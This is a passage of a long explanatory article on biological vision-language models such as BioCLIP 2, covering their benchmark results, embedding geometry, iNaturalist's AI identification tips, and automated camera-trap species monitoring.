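| Plant disease (PlantDoc) | 22.3 ± 3.3 | 38.6 ± 3.0 | 39.5 ± 2.3 | 40.4 ± 3.7 |
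| Mean | 42.7 | 47.3 | 49.0 | 57.5 |

BioCLIP 2 had the highest score on every test, but about four fifths of its average lead over DINOv2 came from the tests on animal traits and herbarium specimens. On the tests for plant disease and fish, it was ahead by only about two points.

The herbarium test is similar to naming species. A program receives images of pressed plants, some from species with labels and some from species without, and must sort them all into species. BioCLIP 2 was built to separate species, so a large gain is unsurprising. The protection against copied images was also weakest on this test. The team searched for near-duplicates as well as exact copies of wildlife photographs, but didn't search for near-duplicates of museum specimens because the method is unreliable for them. Without the herbarium test, BioCLIP 2's average lead falls from 14.8 to 10.9 points over CLIP and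 from 10.2 to 7.6 points over DINOv2.

AwA2 is a later version of the animal dataset that Lampert and colleagues assembled, with the same 50 animals and 85 attributes. A classifier learns the attributes from photographs of 45 animals and predicts them for the other five. BioCLIP 2's own training data probably included those five, though. Because the attributes describe whole species, a model that places a new animal near its relatives can predict many attributes correctly without detecting them in the photograph.

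The same is true of FishNet, where a classifier predicts nine yes-or-no facts, such as whether a fish can live in fresh water. The photograph may show no sign of the answer, but the species determines it. Correct predictions are useful to someone who wants to know a fish's habitat, but they aren't evidence that the model detects anything beyond the species.

NeWT is better evidence. It contains 164 yes-or-no tasks on appearance, behaviour, context and counting, including telling young animals from adults of the same species. A simple classifier learns each task using 50 to 100 images for each answer. BioCLIP 2 made about a third fewer errors than DINOv2, with error rates of 10.9% and 16.3% on the test images. The original BioCLIP did slightly worse than CLIP, so training on names doesn't always help with such tasks.

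The evidence for reuse is weakest on PlantDoc, a plant disease dataset. The classifier gets one labelled photograph of each class. Each class combines a plant with its condition, such as healthy apple leaves, so recognising the plant narrows the choice. BioCLIP 2 and BioCLIP both scored well above CLIP. But BioCLIP 2 beat BioCLIP by only 0.9 points, far less than the reported error on either score, so there is no clear sign that its extra training helped with disease. On PlantVillage, a collection of healthy and diseased leaves included in the naming tasks, BioCLIP 2 scored 25.1%, below the 28.5% scored by SigLIP, a general model.

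### More images and a larger encoder

Gu and colleagues tested the effect of dataset size by training the same model on random samples of 1, 10 and 50 million images, as well as on all 214 million. Results on the five tests generally improved with each increase. On AwA2, however, the model trained on 1 million images did worse than the CLIP model it started from, while those trained on larger datasets did better.

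One plausible explanation is that CLIP had learned about traits such as stripes and hooves from web captions, and that training on names disrupted this knowledge before replacing it with something better. A million images is only about one per taxon in the full dataset, so the model has little chance to learn what photographs of a species have in common.

A separate experiment used the same starting model and training method as BioCLIP 2, but trained on TreeOfLife-10M, the original BioCLIP's dataset. The table also includes BioCLIP 2.5 Huge, a 2026 successor, with scores from the *Model Card for BioCLIP 2.5 Huge* by Imageomics, the research institute behind the BioCLIP models.

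| Test | Starting CLIP | Trained on TreeOfLife-10M | BioCLIP 2 (214 million) | BioCLIP 2.5 Huge (233 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FishNet | 27.9 | 35.1 | 39.8 | 48.5 |
| NeWT | 83.4 | 84.2 | 89.1 | 90.0 |
| AwA2 | 61.6 | 57.4 | 69.5 | 72.9 |
| Herbarium 19 | 18.2 | 30.4 | 48.6 | 51.9 |
| PlantDoc | 22.3 | 38.7 | 40.4 | 41.9 |
| Mean | 42.7 | 49.2 | 57.5 | 61.0 |

Almost all the improvement on plant disease came with the first 10 million training images, while most of the improvement on NeWT came later. The trait score was still below CLIP's at 10 million images, but the original BioCLIP, trained on the same images, reached 65.9. BioCLIP has a smaller encoder and started from a different version of CLIP. Because the test has only five animals, these differences may affect the trait score as much as the amount of data does.

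BioCLIP 2.5 Huge has a larger encoder but only 9% more training images. Imageomics' *Vision Foundation Models for the Tree of Life* highlights the model's 8.7-point gain on FishNet, which is bigger than the gain from expanding the training data from TreeOfLife-10M to the full dataset. The larger encoder is a more likely cause than the extra images, although the team also changed how they filtered the images.

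### Species with similar ways of life

Gu and colleagues looked for an explanation in the geometry of the embeddings. First, they found that ecologically similar species lie near each other. In plots of fish embeddings, freshwater and saltwater species overlap for CLIP and move apart as training data grows. In a plot of Darwin's finches, from the Galápagos, BioCLIP 2's embeddings are ordered roughly by beak size.

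The plots use t-SNE, a method that reduces embeddings of hundreds of numbers to two dimensions and is designed to keep close neighbours together. It can distort larger distances, so an orderly row of finches suggests a link to beak size but does not measure it. The FishNet score is firmer evidence that a classifier can recover habitat from the embeddings.

Ancestry could produce both patterns. Taxonomic labels place related species together, and relatives often share a habitat or a diet. Among the finches, the warbler finches have the smallest beaks and belong to the oldest branch of the family tree. Gu and colleagues accept this link and attribute the pattern to the taxonomic labels. Showing that the model had learned about ecology beyond ancestry would require testing it on close relatives with different ways of life, or distant relatives with similar ones.

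Training on taxonomic names doesn't guarantee that embeddings follow the family tree. *Morphology-Aware Multimodal Representation Learning for Insect Phylogenetic Reconstruction* (2026) built family trees of insects from several models' embeddings and compared them with a reference tree. On a scale where 0 means identical trees and 1 means trees with no groupings in common, the original BioCLIP scored 0.87. DINOv2, which was trained without names, came closer at 0.72, although neither was very close. The comparison didn't include BioCLIP 2.

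### Differences of sex and age

The second finding is that more training data improved both the recognition of a species across sexes and ages and the ability to tell those sexes and ages apart. This happened even though training pulls all photographs of a species towards the same names, which might be expected to erase such differences. Gu and colleagues tested 81 bird species whose males and females look different. They trained one classifier to name the species from females and tested it on males, and used another to tell males from females. They ran similar tests with young and adult animals.

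To measure how well two groups separate, they used the Fisher discriminant ratio:

$$\mathrm{FDR}=\frac{\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}$$

Here $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the average embeddings of two groups, such as males and females, and the $\sigma$ terms measure the spread within each group. With more training data, the averages moved closer together, but the spread shrank faster, so the ratio rose and the sexes became easier to tell apart. For example, if the squared distance between the averages falls to a quarter and the spread to an eighth, the ratio doubles.

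The team also measured where the differences point. Each species has a prototype, the embedding that represents it. Let the columns of *U* be perpendicular directions that span the species prototypes, and let the columns of *D* be the differences between the average male and female, or young and adult, of each species. Then

$$\rho=\frac{\lVert U^{\top}D\rVert_F^2}{\lVert D\rVert_F^2}$$

is the share of those differences that lies in directions used to distinguish species. A value of 0 means that the two kinds of difference are at right angles, or orthogonal. The share fell as the training data grew. Some near-orthogonality is expected by chance, since a random direction among 768 dimensions has only about a tenth of its squared length in the span of 81 prototypes. The fall is more informative than a low value by itself.

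Theorem 5.1 of the BioCLIP 2 paper offers a reason why training tolerates such differences. Let $\mu_s$ be the prototype of the photographed species, and write the photograph's embedding as $\mu_s+\delta$, where $\delta$ is the variation due to age, sex or anything else. For nearly orthogonal species, the theorem gives the effect of $\delta$ on the loss as

$$\delta^{\top}\left[\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\left(\sum_k w_k\mu_k\mu_k^{\top}-\mu_s\mu_s^{\top}\right)\right]\delta,\qquad w_k=\frac{\exp(\mu_s^{\top}\mu_k/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(\mu_s^{\top}\mu_j/\tau)}$$

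As before, $\tau$ is the temperature. The weight $w_k$ is the probability that the model gives species *k* for a photograph exactly at $\mu_s$.

The proof puts $\mu_s+\delta$ into the contrastive loss and approximates the change for small $\delta$:

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}\approx\frac{(m-\mu_s)^{\top}\delta}{\tau}+\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\,\delta^{\top}\left(\sum_k w_k\mu_k\mu_k^{\top}-mm^{\top}\right)\delta,\qquad m=\sum_k w_k\mu_k$$

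It then assumes that $w_s$ is close to 1, so $m$ is close to $\mu_s$. That removes the first term and turns the second into the theorem's expression.

This step is flawed because the second term also shrinks towards zero as $w_s$ approaches 1, at the same rate as the first. There is no good reason to drop one and keep the other, and for a small enough $\delta$ the dropped term is generally larger. The theorem's expression is therefore an unreliable estimate of the penalty for a variation that overlaps with species differences.

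The main conclusion survives, and it needs neither the approximation nor orthogonal species. If $\delta$ is orthogonal to every prototype, then $\mu_k^{\top}\delta=0$ for every species *k*, and

$$(\mu_s+\delta)^{\top}\mu_k=\mu_s^{\top}\mu_k$$

Every score stays the same, so the loss does too.

This also resolves an apparent conflict between the two findings. The theorem assumes that species prototypes are nearly orthogonal, but the first finding is that related species cluster. Gu and colleagues argue elsewhere in the paper that shared taxonomic ranks keep the prototypes from spreading out evenly. A small example shows that clustering is compatible with harmless variation. Suppose the vesper sparrow's prototype is (1, 0, 0), the song sparrow's is (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the temperature is 0.1.

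| Embedding of a vesper sparrow photograph | Score for vesper sparrow | Score for song sparrow | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.127 |
| (1, 0, 0.2) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.127 |
| (1, 0.2, 0) | 1 | 0.92 | 0.371 |

Although the two prototypes are far from orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of 0.8, a variation along the third axis adds nothing to the loss. A variation of the same size towards the song sparrow nearly triples it. If young vesper sparrows differed from adults in a feature that also distinguishes the two species, training would discourage the model from representing that difference.

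CLIP-style models compare only the directions of embeddings, so the program rescales each one to a length of 1. Rescaling (1, 0, 0.2) slightly lowers both scores and raises the loss from 0.127 to 0.132, so even an orthogonal variation increases the loss a little. BioCLIP 2 also has 952,000 taxa but only 768 dimensions, so its prototypes may span all 768 and leave no direction orthogonal to every prototype. In practice, dissimilar species hardly matter, because their weights $w_k$ are close to zero. A difference between young and adult sparrows can overlap with a mushroom's prototype and barely raise the loss, provided it doesn't make the bird resemble another sparrow species.

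The argument explains why training can leave differences of sex and age in the embedding, but not why it makes them easier to detect, because an embedding without those differences would have the same loss. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved why separation improves with more data.

### What the text contributed

BioCLIP 2 differs from its starting model in several ways, and the experiments separate the effects of only some of them. Training CLIP on TreeOfLife-10M without web captions raised its average on the five tests from 42.7 to 48.5. Adding the captions raised it to 49.2, and switching to the much larger dataset raised it to 57.5. More than half the total gain therefore came with the larger dataset, which has more species, more images of each species and many more museum specimens.

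The kind of data matters as well as the amount. BioTrove-CLIP, also trained on biological images and their names, averaged 41.7, slightly below CLIP. Its images came only from iNaturalist, and its encoder is smaller than BioCLIP 2's. Either could have lowered its score, but the original BioCLIP averaged 49.0 with an encoder the same size as BioTrove-CLIP's.

The taxonomic hierarchy seems to have contributed less, since training on scientific names alone lowered the FishNet score only slightly.

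Training on general web captions gave no overall advantage on these tests. Among models without special biological training, the image-only DINOv2 averaged 47.3, SigLIP 45.8 and CLIP 42.7. The newer versions ranked in the same order, with DINOv3 at 48.6 and SigLIP 2 at 46.6, according to Imageomics. The exception was animal traits, where CLIP and both versions of SigLIP scored between 61 and 68 on AwA2, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 scored about 48. Web captions may have helped here because people who write about animals mention many of the properties in the AwA2 table.

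*Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (2026) found no significant difference between DINOv2 and SigLIP when each encoder was connected to a language model and the combined model was tested on broader categories whose names had not appeared in its training on images. The language model could supply the knowledge that a sparrow is a bird, so the encoder may not have needed training on text.

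An encoder can learn the visual differences between species from images alone. *DINOv3* (2025) trained an encoder this way, then used species labels to train a simple classifier on its embeddings. The classifier reached 89.8% accuracy on the wildlife photographs of iNat21, compared with 87.0% for the best model trained with text.

Training on names may do more to make those differences easy to use with few labels. With five labelled photographs per category, a classifier on BioCLIP 2's embeddings averaged 78.3% accuracy across the naming tasks, compared with 61.2% for one on DINOv2's. The gap ranged from almost nothing on camera-trap images to 74.6 points on one insect collection (89.3% against 14.7%).

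None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the names. The image-only models didn't train on BioCLIP 2's images, and the one-hot version of BioCLIP 2 changed the loss as well as removing the text. A cleaner experiment would continue training DINOv2 on TreeOfLife-200M without labels and repeat the five tests. If it matched BioCLIP 2 on NeWT, the biological images would explain the gain there, and if it fell well short, the names would be a more likely explanation.

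## Can these models help people observe?

A birdwatcher looking at an unfamiliar sparrow could use a model to find photographs that match a description, explain a suggested name, or tell her what to check before the bird flies off. Most identification apps concentrate on the name. In *Exploring the landscape of automated species identification apps*, Truong and Van der Wal (2024) counted 206 apps for identifying wild species, with an estimated 125 million downloads. Typically, the user takes a picture and the app returns one or more names, with some information about each species.

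### Finding photographs by description

iNaturalist is a nonprofit platform where people post wildlife photographs and help one another identify them. In June 2024, it released a demonstration that searches 10 million of these photographs by text. For example, when a user types "a bird eating fruit", the program ranks the photographs by how well CLIP matches them to those words. iNaturalist used CLIP without training it further on its own photographs.

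Such a search could save researchers a lot of time, because species records leave out much of what the photographs show. Biologists examining iNaturalist images had already found that the endangered red-bellied macaw eats many more foods than the single palm fruit assumed in its recovery plans. Others had found hermit crabs using plastic waste as shells.

Users who tried the demonstration had mixed results. A search for "road kill" worked well. A search for birds feeding on flowers gave nearly perfect results for hummingbirds but random ones for magpie robins. When one user searched for galls on a particular plant, the results showed galls but were not limited to that plant. Another user searched for white flowers within a genus and got mostly flowers of other colors. A user who searched for "gravestone", hoping to find plants growing in cemeteries, also got sandy ground and khaki trousers.

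CLIP seems to have done best when the query described a familiar object or scene. The hummingbird result may not show that CLIP recognised feeding, since many photographs of hummingbirds include a flower. The gall search required CLIP to find two things in a particular relation, which it also failed to do in the tests of attribute binding.

A search can be useful even if most of its results are wrong. One user searched for snakes eating birds or frogs and estimated that only 5% to 10% of the results showed a snake eating anything. But the results included a record that a project dedicated to snake predation had missed. A person can skip the wrong photographs quickly, so errors are a much smaller problem here than in automated monitoring.

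Users can't tell how many relevant photographs a search has missed. *INQUIRE* (2024) makes it possible to measure this by matching 250 expert-level queries about species, appearance, behaviour and context to all the relevant photographs in a set of five million from iNaturalist. There are 33,000 matches in total, an average of 132 per query, so someone browsing at random would see about 38,000 photographs for every match.

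The benchmark has two tasks. In the first, a program ranks all five million photographs. In the second, it reorders 100 photographs that an earlier search selected. The second task suits slower generative models, which can check each photograph for details such as whether a snake is eating a bird, but reordering can't recover a photograph that the earlier search didn't select.

INQUIRE's main score is mean average precision over the first 50 results, which is highest when the relevant photographs come first. When the benchmark appeared, no model scored above 50%. Some later models have improved on parts of it, including BioCAP, which was trained on captions.

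### Explaining an identification

iNaturalist has long had a separate model that suggests species for a photograph but gives no reasons. Its users often do give reasons. One remark that iNaturalist quoted in 2024 explains that a frog is a striped rocket frog because its white stripe runs from the eye to above the leg, whereas a rainforest rocket frog's stripe runs to the groin. The organisation wanted to train a vision-language model on photographs and remarks like this one, so that it could explain the suggestions.

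One user saw a risk of circular reasoning. If people accept a wrong suggestion from the identification model, a second model may learn to justify it. The user pointed to more than 100,000 records labelled as common dandelion, many of which probably show other species in the same group.

On June 10, 2025, iNaturalist announced a $1.5 million grant from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, to develop the idea with generative AI. According to Scientific American's *Why iNaturalist Users Freaked Out over a Google AI Grant*, the organisation planned to have a demonstration by the end of the year. It would explain why the identification model suggested a species and how to tell similar species apart.

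Many users objected. Some worried about the energy and water that generative AI consumes, some expected it to invent false identification advice, and some feared it would devalue taxonomists' work. Some said they would delete their accounts. iNaturalist apologised for communicating poorly and said Google would get no special access to users' data. It also promised to drop the demonstration if it proved unhelpful, too flawed or too harmful to the environment. Executive director Scott Loarie said there was "no way" the organisation would put "AI generated slop" on the site. iNaturalist said in *What is this*, a forum thread about the grant, that it was considering letting users opt out.

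On December 3, iNaturalist (2025) released a demonstration that was smaller than originally planned and used only volunteers' text. It drew on 1.27 million remarks and comments by 28 experienced identifiers and four staff members. The team removed short remarks, records not identified to species, and some species such as cats and dogs, which left about 182,000. They kept species with at least 50 remarks from at least three people, and chose the top 150. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro summarised the remarks for each species, with links to the originals.

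These summaries explain how people recognise a species rather than why the identification model suggested it, which may be more useful to a learner. If the model identified a vesper sparrow from the grass behind it, an accurate explanation of that suggestion would teach her nothing about sparrows. But a summary that mentions the eye-ring could make the suggestion look better founded than it is, because the summary is the same for every photograph of the species, whether or not the ring is visible in hers.

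iNaturalist assessed the demonstration by collecting votes and comments on the summaries and the remarks behind them. This is a good way to find errors, but it doesn't measure whether people who read a summary identify more photographs correctly.

Most errors users reported were true statements applied too widely. A staff member's remarks about red-headed garter snakes were accurate for coastal California, where he identifies most of them, but not for the species across North America. The rattlesnake summary's advice was to look for the rattle, which two whole genera have. Another summary described monarch butterfly eggs as oblong or conical with fine vertical ridges. A user on iNaturalist's forum noted that this separates an egg from a drop of plant sap, but not from the eggs of many other butterflies. In each case, the person who made the original remark was probably answering a narrower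 question, which the summary omitted.

The staff member thought the demonstration's summaries did well at distinguishing two newts that people in California often confuse. Summaries can also spare readers repetition. A user in *What is this* imagined more than a thousand remarks, in various wordings and languages, all saying that black-eyed Susan has hairy leaves and stems. Still, several users preferred the original remarks, and one on iNaturalist's forum suggested using AI only to select the most relevant ones.

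iNaturalist changed course in early 2026. A post in *Is the iNat directorship taking iNat in the right direction*, another forum thread, announced a search system for existing remarks "without summarizing or altering" them. The result was Identification Tips, which was running by June. As iNaturalist's *How to use Identification Tips* explains, users nominate helpful remarks for a species and vote on them. Readers can filter the remarks by life stage, which would help with the monarch eggs, and open the original record to see its context.

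People selected all the remarks in the first version. iNaturalist's *New search and sort tool for identifying* says that AI might later help to sort them. Users mainly complained that they could nominate only remarks attached to an identification, since identifiers often give their reasons later, in a separate comment, after someone asks. People were still posting new questions about nominating tips on iNaturalist's forum in November 2026. The project set out to have AI explain AI suggestions, but it had produced a public tool in which people explain identifications to one another.

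### Why an accurate description can be useless

A user on iNaturalist's forum described trying to learn to identify the convergent lady beetle from the demonstration. Its summary mentioned two converging lines on the pronotum, the plate behind the head. The user began confirming other people's identifications wherever the lines were clear, then discovered that two related species can have them too. The summary came from remarks comparing the beetle with a different genus, which the lines do rule out.

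The value of a feature therefore depends on which species are still possible. Mutual information, which Zang and colleagues used to choose phrases for CLIP, can measure that value. Let *Y* be the species and *F* whether the observer sees the feature. The information she gains on average is

$$I(Y;F)=H(Y)-\sum_f P(f)\,H(Y\mid f)$$

where *H* is her uncertainty. With two possible species, one of which has probability *p*,

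$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

If the two species are equally likely, her uncertainty is 1 bit, which a decisive yes-or-no answer would remove. Suppose observers see a feature in 90% of individuals of species A and 10% of species B. Seeing it raises the probability of A to 90%, and not seeing it raises the probability of B to 90%. Either way, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so she gains about 0.53 bits. If the figures are 60% and 40%, she gains only about 0.03 bits.

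| Seen in species A | Seen in species B | Probability of A if she sees it | Average information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 0.53 |
| 60% | 40% | 60% | 0.03 |
| 95% | 95% | 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0% | 100% | 0.11 |

The last row could describe a feature like the vesper sparrow's white outer tail feathers, which are hard to see unless the bird flies. Seeing them would settle the question, but an observer usually won't see them and so will learn little from looking.

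Listing more features doesn't necessarily help. "A small brown bird with a streaked breast, a conical beak and a long tail" is a fluent and accurate description of a vesper sparrow, but it also fits a song sparrow, so it barely helps someone tell them apart. Features that differ only slightly between the species add up slowly. If each feature occurs in 60% of one species and 40% of the other, an observer needs six independent features, all pointing to the same species, to be at least as confident as she would be from one feature that occurs in 90% of one and 10% of the other.

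A language model can easily produce such a description, because people often write about features that a bird shares with its relatives. To produce a useful explanation, a model must identify which look-alikes the observer is considering and choose features that differ between them. iNaturalist similarly recommends tips that compare a species with others like it.

How common each species is also matters. The convergent lady beetle has more than 100 times as many records as either of its two look-alikes. If there were 100 convergent lady beetles for each beetle of one look-alike species, someone who called them all convergent would be right 99% of the time but would misidentify every look-alike. The lines would appear to work very well, even though the person hadn't used them. Someone checking a tip against existing records could easily be misled this way.

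### What to check or photograph next

While the bird is still there, an observer can collect more evidence. A program could rank the possible checks by how much information each would give, multiplied by the chance that she can make it. If the eye-ring would give 0.53 bits and she has an even chance of seeing the head clearly, checking it gives about 0.27 bits on average. White tail feathers that show in 98% of one species and 2% of the other would give 0.86 bits, but if she has only a one-in-five chance of seeing the tail spread, that check gives an average of 0.17 bits. The program should suggest the eye-ring first. If the bird is about to take off, it should suggest the tail instead, because she is then more likely to see it spread.

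This calculation assumes that her chance of a clear view is the same for both species. It also requires the program to distinguish a missing feature from a hidden one. A model that infers features from the species may report white outer tail feathers on a bird whose tail is folded, so the program would never prompt her to watch it fly.

iNaturalist has tried a simpler form of this help. Its December 2025 demonstration included photo tips that the AI wrote from the same remarks as the summaries. A staff member thought that such remarks could be useful for telling people, for example, that a mushroom needs a photograph of its gills. These tips are the same for everyone who photographs the species. A user on iNaturalist's forum asked for tips in real time, which could take account of the pictures someone already has.

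The best advice can also depend on the place. One user said that in Sonoma County, California, colour is enough to identify a certain caddisfly, but elsewhere in its range people need to examine finer anatomy. In early 2026, iNaturalist was planning to test photo tips later that year, because poor photographs are a common problem for identifiers. Success would be fairly easy to measure by comparing how many records identifiers can name to species with and without the tips.

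### Do people learn from the models?

People can answer more accurately with a model's help without learning anything. Someone who identifies 60% of sparrows correctly on her own can reach 90% by copying a model that is right 90% of the time. If she drops back to 60% without the model, she hasn't become better at identifying sparrows. A study of learning therefore has to test people without the model.

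*Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* (Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that taught people difficult categories, including butterfly species. The program used a model of the learner to choose example images. It showed each image with its category name and highlighted the parts that a classifier associated with that category. People then classified new images without the highlighting and, on average, did better than people taught by earlier methods. This is evidence of learning, though it doesn't show how long the learning lasts.

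Chang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Making a Bird AI Expert Work for You and Me*, tried to extract knowledge from a bird-recognition model that could teach people. They looked for regions of a photograph that matter to experts but that novices overlook. In a study of 15,000 trials, showing these regions helped people with different levels of bird knowledge recognise birds they couldn't before. Participants had this help during the test, as if they were using a field guide, so the result is better evidence of assisted recognition than of lasting skill.

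A newer method shows people how look-alikes differ instead of pointing out features they share. *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion* (Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to turn a picture of one category into another while changing as little else as possible. Turning one sparrow species into another, for example, might remove the eye-ring but keep the pose and background. In the paper's user studies, people taught with these pictures became better at telling similar categories apart than people taught by conventional methods.

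All three studies used pictures or highlighted regions to teach people. They support the idea that a computer can direct attention to useful features, but they don't show that people learn from a vision-language model's written explanations. A sentence may be easier to remember than a highlighted patch, but the reader has to know what a word like "pronotum" means and find that part on the beetle. Several iNaturalist users raised this problem, and one suggested showing a monarch beside its look-alike, the viceroy, with an arrow pointing to the band on the viceroy's hindwing.

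### Wrong explanations and misplaced trust

Explanations can make people trust a model more without helping them notice its mistakes. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested four kinds of visual explanation with nearly 1,000 people, using tasks that included bird identification. Some explanations highlighted regions of the photograph, and others matched parts of it to similar parts of training images. People who judged the model's answers with these explanations tended to trust the answers even when they were wrong. The explanations for right and wrong answers were too similar for people to tell which answers were right.

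More trust in a model isn't necessarily an improvement. Suppose a model suggests 100 names and 90 are right. A user accepts 80% of both the right and the wrong names without explanations, and 95% of both with them. The explanations lead her to accept more right names, but the number of wrong names she accepts also rises, from 8 to 9.5 on average. In both cases, 90% of the names she accepts are right. To improve that figure, the explanations would have to make her reject a larger share of the wrong names than of the right ones.

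An explanation that a model derives from its own answer can't do this. Such a model will mention a white eye-ring whenever it answers "vesper sparrow", even when the bird is a song sparrow, much as the concept bottleneck model reported a blue crown on a yellow-crowned blue jay. The user may take the eye-ring as a second piece of evidence, but it adds no information beyond the name. She can avoid this mistake by checking the bird before reading the model's explanation, provided the ring is visible and she knows what one looks like.

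Explanations can also mislead by leaving out doubt. An identifier on iNaturalist's forum checked the demonstration's summaries for *Euphorbia davidii* and *Euphorbia dentata*, two spurges that people often confuse and can seldom tell apart in photographs. He found that the AI had picked the correct features and ranked them correctly by importance, but that it sounded too confident and tended to leave out the hesitation in the original remarks. He noticed this because he knew the plants, but a beginner would have had to read the original remarks to learn that many photographs of these two species can't be identified.

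## Can these models monitor a site automatically?

A camera that photographs every passing animal soon produces more pictures than people can check. Candid Critters, a volunteer project in North Carolina, collected 2.2 million wildlife images from 2016 to 2019, more than half of them showing white-tailed deer (Cohen, Schliep and colleagues, 2026, *Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data*). A model can label a collection of that size within a day or so. Some labels will be wrong, and how much the errors matter depends on how ecologists use the labels.

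### From photographs to estimates

Camera-trap software usually starts with a detector, which looks for animals and sets aside empty frames. A common choice, MegaDetector, draws a box around each animal without naming it. The program crops the picture to the box, removing much of the background, and a classifier names the animal in the crop. People then decide which names to check. A statistical model uses the records to estimate where each species occurs.

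SpeciesNet, a Google system, handles detection, cropping and naming. *Automated wildlife identification from ALA camera-trap images using SpeciesNet* (Sharma and Zhao, 2026) describes how the system works. Its more than 2,000 labels include species, broader groups such as the cat family, and "blank" and "vehicle". If the user enters a country, SpeciesNet rules out species that don't live there.

SpeciesNet is an image classifier that chooses from a fixed list of labels, unlike BioCLIP 2, a vision-language model that can compare a crop with any name the user types. But SpeciesNet was trained on more than 65 million camera-trap images, while only about 0.3% of BioCLIP 2's training images came from camera traps. According to Google Research's *Where wild things roam*, which used test images from camera-trap projects, SpeciesNet detected 99.4% of the images containing animals and named a species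 83% of the time. WWF's *Using the power of AI to identify and track species* reports that 94.5% of its species names are correct. If both figures describe the same images, SpeciesNet gives the correct species for about 78% of them.

### 546 cameras over time

Ecologists often leave a camera in one place for months or years, so they need a model that keeps working there as the seasons change. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called StreamTrap to test this. The benchmark uses 546 cameras from 17 public datasets, each with more than 1,000 images covering at least six months, and divides each camera's images into intervals of about 30 days. A model may train on labelled images from past intervals but must classify images from the next one. Its score for a camera is its balanced accuracy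 in each interval, averaged over the intervals.

The team first tested BioCLIP 2 zero-shot, giving it a list of the species known at each camera. It averaged 84.3%, compared with 72.3% for CLIP, but its scores varied widely between cameras, exceeding 90% at 161 and falling between 50% and 80% at another 162.

Real monitoring is harder than this test. Jeon and colleagues kept only images in which MegaDetector detected an animal with high confidence, and they left out images with more than one species. They also excluded any species with fewer than 10 images in an interval. The main test of BioCLIP 2 therefore included no empty frames or very rare species.

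### Why fine-tuning made the model worse

Fine-tuning a model on labelled images from a camera with poor results can make it less accurate. On a subset of 20 cameras, zero-shot BioCLIP 2 averaged 75.8% accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning on all past intervals lowered the average to 53.2%, and accuracy fell at all 20 cameras.

One cause is class imbalance. On average, the two most common species at a camera account for about 71% of its images, with around 4,500 images between them, compared with 49 for the two least common species. A model can lower its training loss by favouring the common species, but this hurts its balanced accuracy. Imbalance causes problems even without changes over time. When the training images came from every interval, including the later ones, ordinary fine-tuning still did worse than zero-shot use at 214 of the 546 cameras.

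The mix of species also changes. To measure this, Jeon and colleagues compared each species' share of the images in consecutive intervals:

$$d_j=\sum_c\left|q_{c,j+1}-q_{c,j}\right|,\qquad \mathrm{TCDS}=\frac{d_1+\dots+d_{n-1}}{n-1}$$

Here *n* is the number of intervals, $q_{c,j}$ is species *c*'s share of the images in interval *j*, and $d_j$ is the total change from that interval to the next. If deer fall from 80% to 50% of the images and foxes rise from 20% to 50%, $d_j$ is 0.6. The average, TCDS, is 0 if the mix never changes and 2 if consecutive intervals share no species. Two cameras the team uses as examples scored 0.12 and 0.77. Snow, plant growth and light also change the backgrounds, so a model that has learned to associate deer with summer grass may do badly in winter.

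### An improved method

Jeon and colleagues got better results by combining two existing techniques. The first, balanced softmax, changes the loss to allow for how many training images each species has:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{n_y\,e^{\eta_y(x)}}{\sum_c n_c\,e^{\eta_c(x)}}$$

In this formula, $\eta_c(x)$ is the model's score for species *c* on image *x*, $n_c$ is the number of training images of that species, and *y* is the correct species. Suppose a camera has 900 training images of deer and 10 of foxes, and the model gives both species the same score for a photograph of a fox. The ordinary loss is 0.69, but the balanced loss is 4.51, so training raises the fox's score much more strongly. If the scores are tied for a photograph of a deer, the balanced loss is only 0.01. The program drops the counts when it classifies new images, which removes the advantage they gave to deer.

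The other technique, LoRA, limits how much fine-tuning can change the model. It keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small trainable correction to some of the model's matrices. For a matrix with 1,024 rows and columns, the version used here trains about 16,000 numbers instead of about a million. This helps preserve BioCLIP 2's existing ability to recognize species that the camera has rarely photographed.

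Neither balanced softmax nor LoRA helped much alone, but combining them did. With training images from all intervals, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 85.9% on a set of 20 cameras, compared with 85.1% for balanced softmax, 86.0% for LoRA and 90.3% for the two together.

When the team went back to training only on past intervals, the combined method averaged 82.2% on the cameras where ordinary fine-tuning had scored 53.2%. The eight cameras with the lowest zero-shot accuracy all improved, by 6 to 27 points. Four of the six with the highest zero-shot accuracy got worse. Fine-tuning therefore seems most worthwhile where the original model does badly.

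Training the same way on images from all intervals gave 90.4%. Nobody could achieve this in practice, because it requires labelled images from the future, but it gives an upper bound for comparison. Jeon and colleagues tried three adjustments to close the gap:

- Raising the scores of species that were rare or absent in the training images, since fine-tuning tends to push those scores too low.
- Averaging the fine-tuned weights with BioCLIP 2's original weights.
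- Going back to a model from an earlier interval, because this January may look more like last January than like December.

On 50 other cameras, these adjustments raised the average from 79.8% to between 83.2% and 86.1%, close to that group's upper bound of 87.0%. But the team used the test labels to choose the best setting or model for each camera, so the gains show what the adjustments could achieve if someone found a way to choose without those labels.

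### When the species list is incomplete

The list of known species made the task much easier for zero-shot BioCLIP 2. Jeon and colleagues tested the model on 10 cameras with all 1,096 labels in StreamTrap as candidates. In a separate test, they kept the short lists but added the rare species they had previously left out. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent.

| Model | Short list | 1,096 candidates | Short list, rare species included |
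|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot BioCLIP 2 | 82.5 | 37.8 | 73.1 |
| Improved method, trained on past intervals | 83.7 | 76.7 | 73.4 |
| Improved method, trained on all intervals | 88.3 | 86.1 | 66.8 |

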